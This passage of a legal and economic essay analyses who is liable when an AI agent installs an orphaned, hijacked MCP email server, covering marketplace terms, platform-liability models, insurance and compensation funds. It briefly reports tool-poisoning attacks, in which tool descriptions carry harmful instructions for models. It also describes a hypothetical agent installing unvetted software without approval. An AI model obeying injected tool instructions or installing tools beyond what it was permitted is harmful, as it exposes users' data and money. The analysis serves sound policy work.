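Computer crime laws generally punish people who act knowingly, which is a difficulty for both plaintiffs. Zweifel-Keegan expects consumer protection law to reach agents' actions more easily than hacking law does. The retailer is in an easier position than OpenAI on this point because its agent broke into nothing and installed a program that did the stealing. The retailer could still have trouble with its email provider. In March 2026 a federal court blocked the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent from logging into Amazon accounts without Amazon's permission, even though the account holders had allowed it. The case was before the Ninth Circuit by June. If the ruling stands, an email provider could object to an unofficial server that connects to its service with only the customer's permission.

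Model and host makers also see this uncertainty. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question.

Two bills in Congress would change who is liable, but neither has become law. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. It would help plaintiffs more against the host's maker than against harbour-dev, because an email server contains no AI. The second bill, from December 2025, would repeal Section 230 two years after it passed, which would expose catalogues to far more liability than the AI LEAD Act would. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and a member would then have to reintroduce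 them.

### Losses that nobody has to pay for

| Loss | Hamburg | California |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 customers' leaked messages | The retailer, perhaps €100 each | Usually nobody |
| €3,000 paid on a forged invoice | The retailer, if the customer proves the link | The retailer, if the court accepts a duty and the customer proves the link |
| The employee's photos | Perhaps the host's maker, without proof of fault | Perhaps the host's maker, if its terms allow a claim |
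| The retailer's €40,000 | Only the stranger, who cannot be found | Only the stranger, who cannot be found |

The retailer could try to recover its losses from the parties above it in the supply chain, but each has a defence. Harbour-dev gave the software away, and German lawyers often compare free software to a gift, where the giver is liable only for intent and gross negligence. The host's maker will have limited its liability in its contract with the retailer. That limit does not bind the retailer's customers. German courts also strike out some standard terms even between businesses, so the retailer might recover part of the money if the host was badly designed. The index has no contract with the retailer.

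Victims in Hamburg therefore depend on the retailer being able to pay. If it goes bankrupt, the customers become ordinary creditors and may receive a few cents per euro. The Directive allows but does not require member states to compensate victims from a fund when nobody is liable or the liable company no longer exists. Such a fund would pay only for the kinds of damage the Directive covers, so the employee might one day claim for the photos, but the customers could not claim for the leak.

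The tool's orphaned status matters most when the agent belongs to a private person. Suppose the customer with the forged invoice had installed mail-mcp on her own computer, using a free, open-source host that volunteers maintain. She would have no retailer to sue, and both the server's author and the host's volunteers are exempt from product liability. The index owes her little, and GitHub is not liable until someone reports the program. Unless the police find the stranger or her bank reverses the payment, she loses the whole €3,000, whether she lives in Hamburg or California.

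## Dividing responsibility in a tool marketplace

The customer who installed mail-mcp on her own computer had no remedy partly because nobody connected with the tool had promised her anything. A marketplace operator can change that by requiring publishers to accept certain duties before it lists their tools, and by making its own promises to users. Operators' current terms mostly leave the risk with the user.

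### Who promises what today

When a company runs its own directory of tools, publishers have to accept its terms. Anthropic requires anyone who submits a tool to formally promise (warrant) that the tool is lawful and that they have the right to offer it. They must also indemnify Anthropic, covering its losses and legal costs if somebody makes a claim over the tool. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025), Mistral AI's *Connectors terms* (2025) and Cursor's publisher terms contain similar indemnities. Anthropic also requires publishers to have a way to receive vulnerability reports and to investigate them with reasonable care. A publisher who disappears breaks that promise, and Anthropic may then remove the tool.

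Users get much weaker promises. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* disclaim responsibility for third-party features and limit what a business customer can recover to the fees it paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make people responsible for what OpenAI's agents do on their behalf and leave them to use third-party apps at their own risk. MCP Market's *Terms of Service* (2026) require users to cover the operator's costs if an AI system misbehaves while using a server they connected.

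Open indexes place fewer obligations on publishers. MCP Registry's *Terms of Service* (2025) forbid malware and misleading entries but contain no indemnity clause. Glama's *Terms of Service* require submitters to warrant that their information is accurate and that they have the right to provide it.

| Operator | What publishers promise | What the operator accepts towards users |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A lawful tool, an indemnity, and handling of vulnerability reports | No responsibility for third-party features |
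| OpenAI | Sole responsibility and an indemnity | No verification of third-party apps |
| Cursor | Sole responsibility and an indemnity that covers users' claims | Manual review, but installation at the user's risk |
| MCP Market | An indemnity for their content and use of the service | At most 12 months' fees or 100 Canadian dollars, whichever is greater |
| Glama | Accurate information, but only from those who submit | No responsibility for accuracy and no payment for indirect losses |
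| MCP Registry | No malware or misleading entries | No warranties and no responsibility for any server |

OpenAI and Cursor also cap their own liability at $100, and Mistral AI at €100. These caps are in the terms that publishers sign, and they limit what a publisher can recover from the company, for instance after an unfair removal. A user harmed by a tool has not signed those terms.

Cursor checks plugins more than most marketplaces do but accepts no more of the risk. According to Cursor's *Marketplace security*, staff review every plugin and every update by hand. Under the publisher terms, however, Cursor does not accept liability by approving a plugin. Even a hobbyist must promise to pay Cursor's legal costs, although publishers may not charge for their plugins and Cursor earns money from its users. Cursor reserves the right to disable installed plugins but accepts no duty to do so.

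### When nobody has signed

An unclaimed listing has no submitter, so nobody has warranted anything about it. Glama reserves the right to keep displaying the listing after the author deletes the source, and decides at its own discretion whether to grant an author's removal request. Glama also disclaims responsibility, and its users agree to cover its losses from claims that arise out of their use of the site.

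If one of the Hamburg retailer's customers sued the operator of an index with terms like these, the operator could try to make the retailer cover the cost. That might fail, because the retailer's agent found the entry, and it is unclear whether an agent's visit to a website binds its deployer to the site's terms.

A signed indemnity does not help much if the publisher has gone. Even if harbour-dev had promised to cover every loss, the operator would still have had to find harbour-dev, and harbour-dev would have needed the money to pay. Other routine arrangements also depend on the publisher being there. Under IBM's *MCP Listing Terms*, IBM is not a party to the agreement between a tool's vendor and the customer. OpenClaw's *Security* page tells people who find a flaw in a third-party skill to report it to the publisher or the source repository, but nobody will read the report if the skill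 is orphaned.

### The deployer, who chose the access

Schneier argues for holding deployers responsible because a company that could escape liability by blaming its AI would have another reason to replace human writers, lawyers and doctors with cheaper software. The deployer also profits from the agent and decides which mailbox it can open. A customer who receives a forged invoice can easily find the deployer because she knows which shop she ordered from.

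*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It gives the agent software a duty to protect its user from harm, but leaves the user with final responsibility for choosing to rely on the whole chain of services. According to OX's researchers in The Hacker News, companies have to vet tools themselves until marketplaces do.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) objects that liability deters nothing if the deployer had no practical way to prevent the harm. It proposes that people deploy agents through a special kind of company with limited liability, but accepts that experience may show a need to hold the owners personally liable more often. The objection is a good one for a deployer whose carefully chosen remote server changes overnight. It is weaker for the Hamburg retailer, which could have stopped its agent from installing unknown servers.

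Liability is meant to compensate people as well as deter harm. The 2,000 customers lost control of their messages whether or not the retailer could have prevented it, and they had no say in the choice of tool. It seems right that the retailer should pay them first. Whether it can then recover the money from anyone else is a harder question, and marketplace terms currently make that difficult.

### The catalogue, which can check once for everyone

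*When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) calls for the platforms that list MCP servers to be the first line of defence, checking servers before release and monitoring them afterwards. The legal idea behind this predates the internet. *Offline Antecedents for Platform Liability*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, explains that common law has long held one party liable for another's wrongs when the wrongdoer is hard to reach and the party held liable can prevent the harm at lower cost.

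In *Foundations for Platform Liability*, Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue that economics does not justify the broad immunity that American platforms enjoy. Many of the people who cause harm cannot pay for it, many victims are outside the platform's own network, and platforms can make money from the activity of bad actors.

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models part of this problem. A platform charges firms a fee *p* each time they interact with a user. A share *λ* of the firms is harmful, and each interaction with a harmful firm causes harm with probability *θ*. The platform pays *w* in damages for each harm. It can detect and block a fraction *e* of the harmful firms at a cost *c(e)*, which rises increasingly fast as *e* grows.

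Blocking a harmful firm saves the platform *θw* in expected damages but loses it the fee *p*. The platform therefore increases its checks until the cost of a little more checking equals the gain:

*c′(e) = λ(θw − p)*

If the platform is not liable, *w* is zero, the right-hand side is negative, and the platform does no checking. Suppose the fee is 10 cents and one in 1,000 uses of a harmful firm's tool causes harm. If the platform owes €50 for each harm, its expected damages are 5 cents per use, so it still prefers to keep the firm. If it owes €500, its expected damages are 50 cents per use, and it gains 40 cents for every use of the tool it prevents. A free index earns no fee, so even a small liability would give it a reason to check, but it would have no income to pay damages with.

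Hua and Spier find that platform liability is unnecessary when the firms on the platform can pay in full for the harm they cause. When they can't, it helps, but making the platform cover the whole shortfall may be excessive. The platform ignores the benefits that firms get from taking part, so heavy liability can lead it to spend too much on checking them. The case for liability is also weaker where users decide whether to deal with each firm. A deployer chooses its tools but its customers don't, which is a reason to hold a catalogue liable for the customers' losses before the deployer's own.

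Zennyo (2023), in *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?*, is more doubtful about platform liability. In Zennyo's model, a platform that shares liability weakens sellers' incentive to invest in safety, and compulsory platform liability is less likely to help consumers when sellers cannot pay. This seems to contradict Hua and Spier's result, but less so when the platform can screen out sellers who cannot pay, because liability then encourages it to do so. Rules that apply only to established platforms may also discourage new ones from entering.

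Both models therefore depend on how well an operator can tell good tools from bad ones, and the evidence on this is mixed. ClawHub's scanners disagreed about most of the skills they flagged, and Koc and colleagues observe that extension marketplaces repeatedly outgrow their systems for establishing trust. If an operator had to pay for every malicious tool it missed, it would probably delete anything doubtful, starting with orphaned tools because nobody would defend them.

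A negligence rule is safer for the operator, which pays only if it skipped a check that a careful operator would have made. *Platform Liability Rules* (Hua and Spier, 2023) compares this rule with strict liability, under which care is no defence. According to Spier and Van Loo's summary of the work, which rule gives better incentives depends largely on how the platform sets its prices.

Lawmakers have long worried that any liability would discourage innovation. Spier and Van Loo respond by citing Galasso and Luo's finding that, on average, high liability increased demand for safer medical devices by more than it discouraged innovation. That finding may not apply to volunteers who run a free index, because they have no paying customers, as device makers do.

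### The least-cost argument in figures

In an illustrative case, a catalogue has 50,000 listings and its scanner flags 1% of them. Staff spend ten minutes on each of the 500 flagged tools, or about 83 hours in total. If 10,000 deployers instead each checked ten tools at five minutes a tool, the work would take about 8,300 hours, roughly 100 times as long.

| Task | Who does it | Calculation | Hours |
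|---|---|---|---|
| Check flagged tools | Catalogue | 500 tools × 10 minutes | 83 |
| Check tools before use | Deployers | 100,000 checks × 5 minutes | 8,333 |
| Check every tool by hand | Catalogue | 50,000 tools × 10 minutes | 8,333 |
| Decide what each tool may access | Deployers | 100,000 decisions × 2 minutes | 3,333 |
| Decide what each tool may access | Catalogue | 100,000 decisions × 15 minutes | 25,000 |

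Almost all of the catalogue's advantage comes from its scanner. If staff had to read every listing, they would need exactly as long as the deployers. In May 2026 ClawHub rated 37.8% of its skills suspicious. At that rate, the catalogue's work would rise to 3,150 hours, still less than half of the deployers' total. Each deployer spends 50 minutes, so with fewer than 100 deployers, catalogue staff would spend more time than they saved. Some real catalogues are larger than this one. Glama lists 82,574 open-source servers, and a 1% flag rate there would mean about 138 hours of review.

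The result reverses when the harm depends on something only the deployer knows. A server that reads email is a small risk when connected to a test mailbox and a serious one when connected to the personnel department's. The deployer already knows which mailbox it is connecting, so it may need only two minutes to decide. A catalogue operator would have to ask every deployer about its systems, which would take 25,000 hours at 15 minutes each. The server's location is another example. The Hacker News reports that OX found 15.6% of the hostnames it examined pointed to machines outside the United States. Using a machine there may break a hospital's rules but make no difference to a games studio in Berlin.

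If one deployer in 1,000 loses €20,000 to theft each year, 10,000 deployers lose €200,000 between them. If the catalogue's 83 hours of work prevent half of those thefts, they save €100,000 and cost about €5,000, at €60 an hour.

Each deployer could then spend ten minutes narrowing what its email tool can read, which cuts any remaining loss by 90%. If all of them did this, they would save another €90,000 but spend €100,000 of working time. If a tenth of the deployers hold sensitive mail and suffer 90% of the remaining losses, those 1,000 could narrow access alone and save €81,000 for €10,000 of working time.

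A rule based on least cost would therefore make the catalogue responsible for a basic check of every listing, and deployers with sensitive data responsible for limiting access. Requiring a florist to take as much care as a hospital would be wasteful.

### The maker of the host application

The main argument for holding the host's maker responsible is that the retailer paid for the host, and the host selected mail-mcp without the retailer choosing it. The maker can also add a check once for all its users, as a catalogue can, and it has paying customers, which most catalogues do not.

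At present, each party tends to hold another responsible. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) studied attacks in which a tool's description contains harmful instructions for the model. Its five reports to four organisations were all rejected. The response for the MCP software kit was that hosts should review tool calls. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, answered that its library is supposed to pass tool information along exactly as specified. deepset, which makes similar software, expects users to vet the servers they connect.

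In the same study, susceptibility to these attacks ranged from 0.4% to 49.7% across 18 models. The company that selects an agent's model can therefore greatly change the risk, and the user may not know which model is running.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that responsibility fall on whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control a risk. The agent's provider would be responsible when the agent exceeds its authority or when required logs are missing. The account holder would be responsible mainly for deliberate misuse and for knowingly overriding warnings. The paper presents this as one possible allocation, since its economic model does not produce a single correct rule.

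The maker also has better access to evidence than the user. Only the host's records can show which catalogue entry the agent saw and whether a person approved it. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that inadequate or selectively kept logs should count as evidence of a design defect and can shift the burden of proof to the party best placed to keep them. This might matter more than any change in the rules on fault to a retailer trying to show what happened on 11 January.

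Host makers can reply that they cannot see inside another party's server. Mail-mcp delivered every email correctly, so an agent that rejected false results, as *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* recommends, would have found nothing to reject. A maker that had to pay for such thefts might allow only its own tools and those of large vendors, which would also benefit it commercially. *Delegation Rights* finds the same temptation among the websites that agents visit, and would hold those websites responsible for "self-preferencing disguised as security enforcement". Host makers need a similar restraint.

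These replies are good reasons not to make the maker insure every tool, but they are weaker when the agent installed the tool without asking anyone. The maker could have prevented the installation with a single automatic request to check whether the account behind the tool was newer than its listing.

### Publishers and volunteers

A publisher knows the code best and is usually the only one who can repair it. In Hua and Spier's model, no one else needs to be liable when the publisher is identified and can pay. A company that sells a tool should therefore be the first held liable for it.

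Most orphaned tools come from people who gave them away for free. Thomas Depierre, an open-source developer, made the volunteers' case in his 2022 essay, *I Am Not a Supplier*. A supplier has a contract and gets paid, unlike a volunteer who puts code online. A company that builds its business on such code got it for free and should not send the author security questionnaires as if it were a customer.

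The argument is persuasive about liability for mistakes, because making volunteers pay would mostly drive them away. It doesn't excuse deliberate harm, and it is weaker for volunteers who have made a specific promise, such as telling users they will fix security flaws within a week.

Marketplace terms should treat paid publishers and volunteers differently. An operator could ask paid publishers for an indemnity, and ask volunteers only to identify themselves honestly and mark a tool as unmaintained when they stop maintaining it. A volunteer who failed to do so would lose the listing but owe no money. Cursor's terms require the wider promise from unpaid publishers, even though every plugin is free.

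### Insurance

A deployer can insure against some of these losses, but ordinary business policies are becoming less useful. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies that applies to any use of AI. Mail-mcp contains no AI, but an insurer could argue that the loss arose because an AI agent chose it.

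Cyber insurance fits the Hamburg case better. It commonly pays for investigators and for customers' claims after a data leak, which would cover much of what the retailer lost. Insurers ask about security before they sell a policy, and they may try to cancel it if an answer was wrong. In 2022 Travelers went to court to cancel the policy of an American manufacturer that had misstated its use of two-factor login, and the parties agreed to cancel it. A retailer that told its insurer it approves all new software, while its agent installed tools without approval, could lose its coverage the same way.

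Cyber insurance may also cover less of a loss when the software involved is old. Chubb, a large cyber insurer, offers a clause that gives customers 45 days to repair a flaw after it appears in the US national vulnerability database. After that, the customer bears a growing share of any loss. The deployer of an orphaned tool would eventually bear the largest share unless it replaced the tool or switched it off. But the 45 days start only when a flaw enters the database, and the four flaws that Glow found in the archived MCP servers had no entries there. The clause may therefore not apply to the most neglected tools.

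Specialised AI policies are new. Armilla, a start-up backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, began selling one in 2025 that pays when an AI system performs worse than expected, such as when a chatbot's accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. An agent that used mail-mcp would have shown no such drop, because the emails all arrived. A buyer should ask whether a policy covers theft by a third-party tool the agent selected, and whether it still does if nobody can identify the tool's publisher.

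Insurers price such policies case by case. As a rough guide, the earlier illustration's one-in-1,000 chance of losing €20,000 has an expected cost of €20 a year, so an insurer that pays out 60% of its premiums in claims would charge about €33. Insurance has an advantage over a marketplace's terms because the insurer can charge more to a deployer that lets its agent install anything.

### A shared fund

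Insurance leaves out people who never thought to buy it, such as the private customer with the €3,000 loss. Compensation for road accidents offers a precedent for helping them. EU law requires every member state to have a body that compensates people injured by unidentified or uninsured drivers. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau does this with money it collects from motor insurers, and so ultimately from insured drivers.

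An anonymous publisher is much like a hit-and-run driver. In the earlier illustration, 10,000 deployers together still lost €100,000 a year after the catalogue's checks. An annual levy of €10 per deployer, plus administration costs, would cover those losses.

A fund would also be open to fraud, as the road schemes are. EU law lets states refuse to pay for property damage when the vehicle responsible is unidentified, because a driver could dent their own car and blame a stranger. Nearly all losses from agent tools are similarly easy to fake. A fraudster could publish a malicious tool anonymously, install it and claim compensation for the money it took. Before paying, a fund would need host logs, a police report and preferably evidence of other victims.

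Another weakness of a flat levy is that careless deployers pay the same as careful ones. The fund could reduce this problem by paying only private individuals and very small businesses, excluding the first few hundred euros of each loss, and reclaiming money from any operator or host maker that skipped a required check.

### Default rules and how they could backfire

A default rule decides who is responsible when no contract does. For unclaimed tools, the simplest rule would be to treat whoever lists a tool as its publisher until someone claims it. An operator who scraped mail-mcp would then have to answer reports, warn users and withdraw the entry when the source changes owners, as a publisher does. The operator could no longer benefit from a listing that nobody is responsible for.

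Under this rule, an operator might delete every unclaimed entry, and people would then find the same tools through a search engine or their model's memory, with no checks at all. Operators would also have a reason to accept doubtful claims, including those from squatters like the ones on Open VSX, since a claim would end their responsibility. Both dangers would be smaller if operators had to check only for ownership and known malware, and if a claim released them only when the claimant had proved control of the source. A volunteer's list of links that earns no income should probably be exempt, although some operators would then reorganise themselves to look like one.

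A second rule could make the host's maker responsible for any tool its agent installs without a person choosing that tool. Makers would respond by asking for approval of everything, and users would soon click "yes" without reading. An approval should therefore count only if the request named the publisher and showed when the account or domain last changed owners. If the host cannot find either fact, it should have to mark it as unknown in the request. The rule should also bar a maker from refusing rivals' tools that pass the same checks as its own.

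Deployers could remain responsible to their own customers, as they largely are under European data protection law, but have a clear right to recover losses from an operator or host maker that failed to meet its own responsibilities. To work, this rule would have to override the indemnities that users now give to catalogues and limit the disclaimers in host makers' contracts. Some operators would raise prices or leave small markets. A liability cap tied to the operator's revenue would make that less likely but would leave some losses unpaid.

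A last rule could make an operator liable for any installation of a tool after it had received credible evidence against that tool, even if it had done nothing wrong before. Competitors would be tempted to send false reports, so the operator would need to be able to pause new installations for a few days while it checked, without owing the publisher anything. If the tool were orphaned, the operator would have to invite existing users to respond to the report.

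In the Hamburg case, the index's operator had listed mail-mcp in 2025, but the stranger's account dated from 2026. An automatic comparison of those dates would have flagged the entry, so the operator would be responsible for skipping the check. The host's maker would be responsible because its agent installed the server without asking anyone. The retailer would pay its customers and then recover only part of the money from the operator and the host's maker, because it had let the agent install software without limits. The private customer, who used a free host run by volunteers, could still recover only from the index's operator, if it earned enough to lose the exemption, or from a fund, if one existed.
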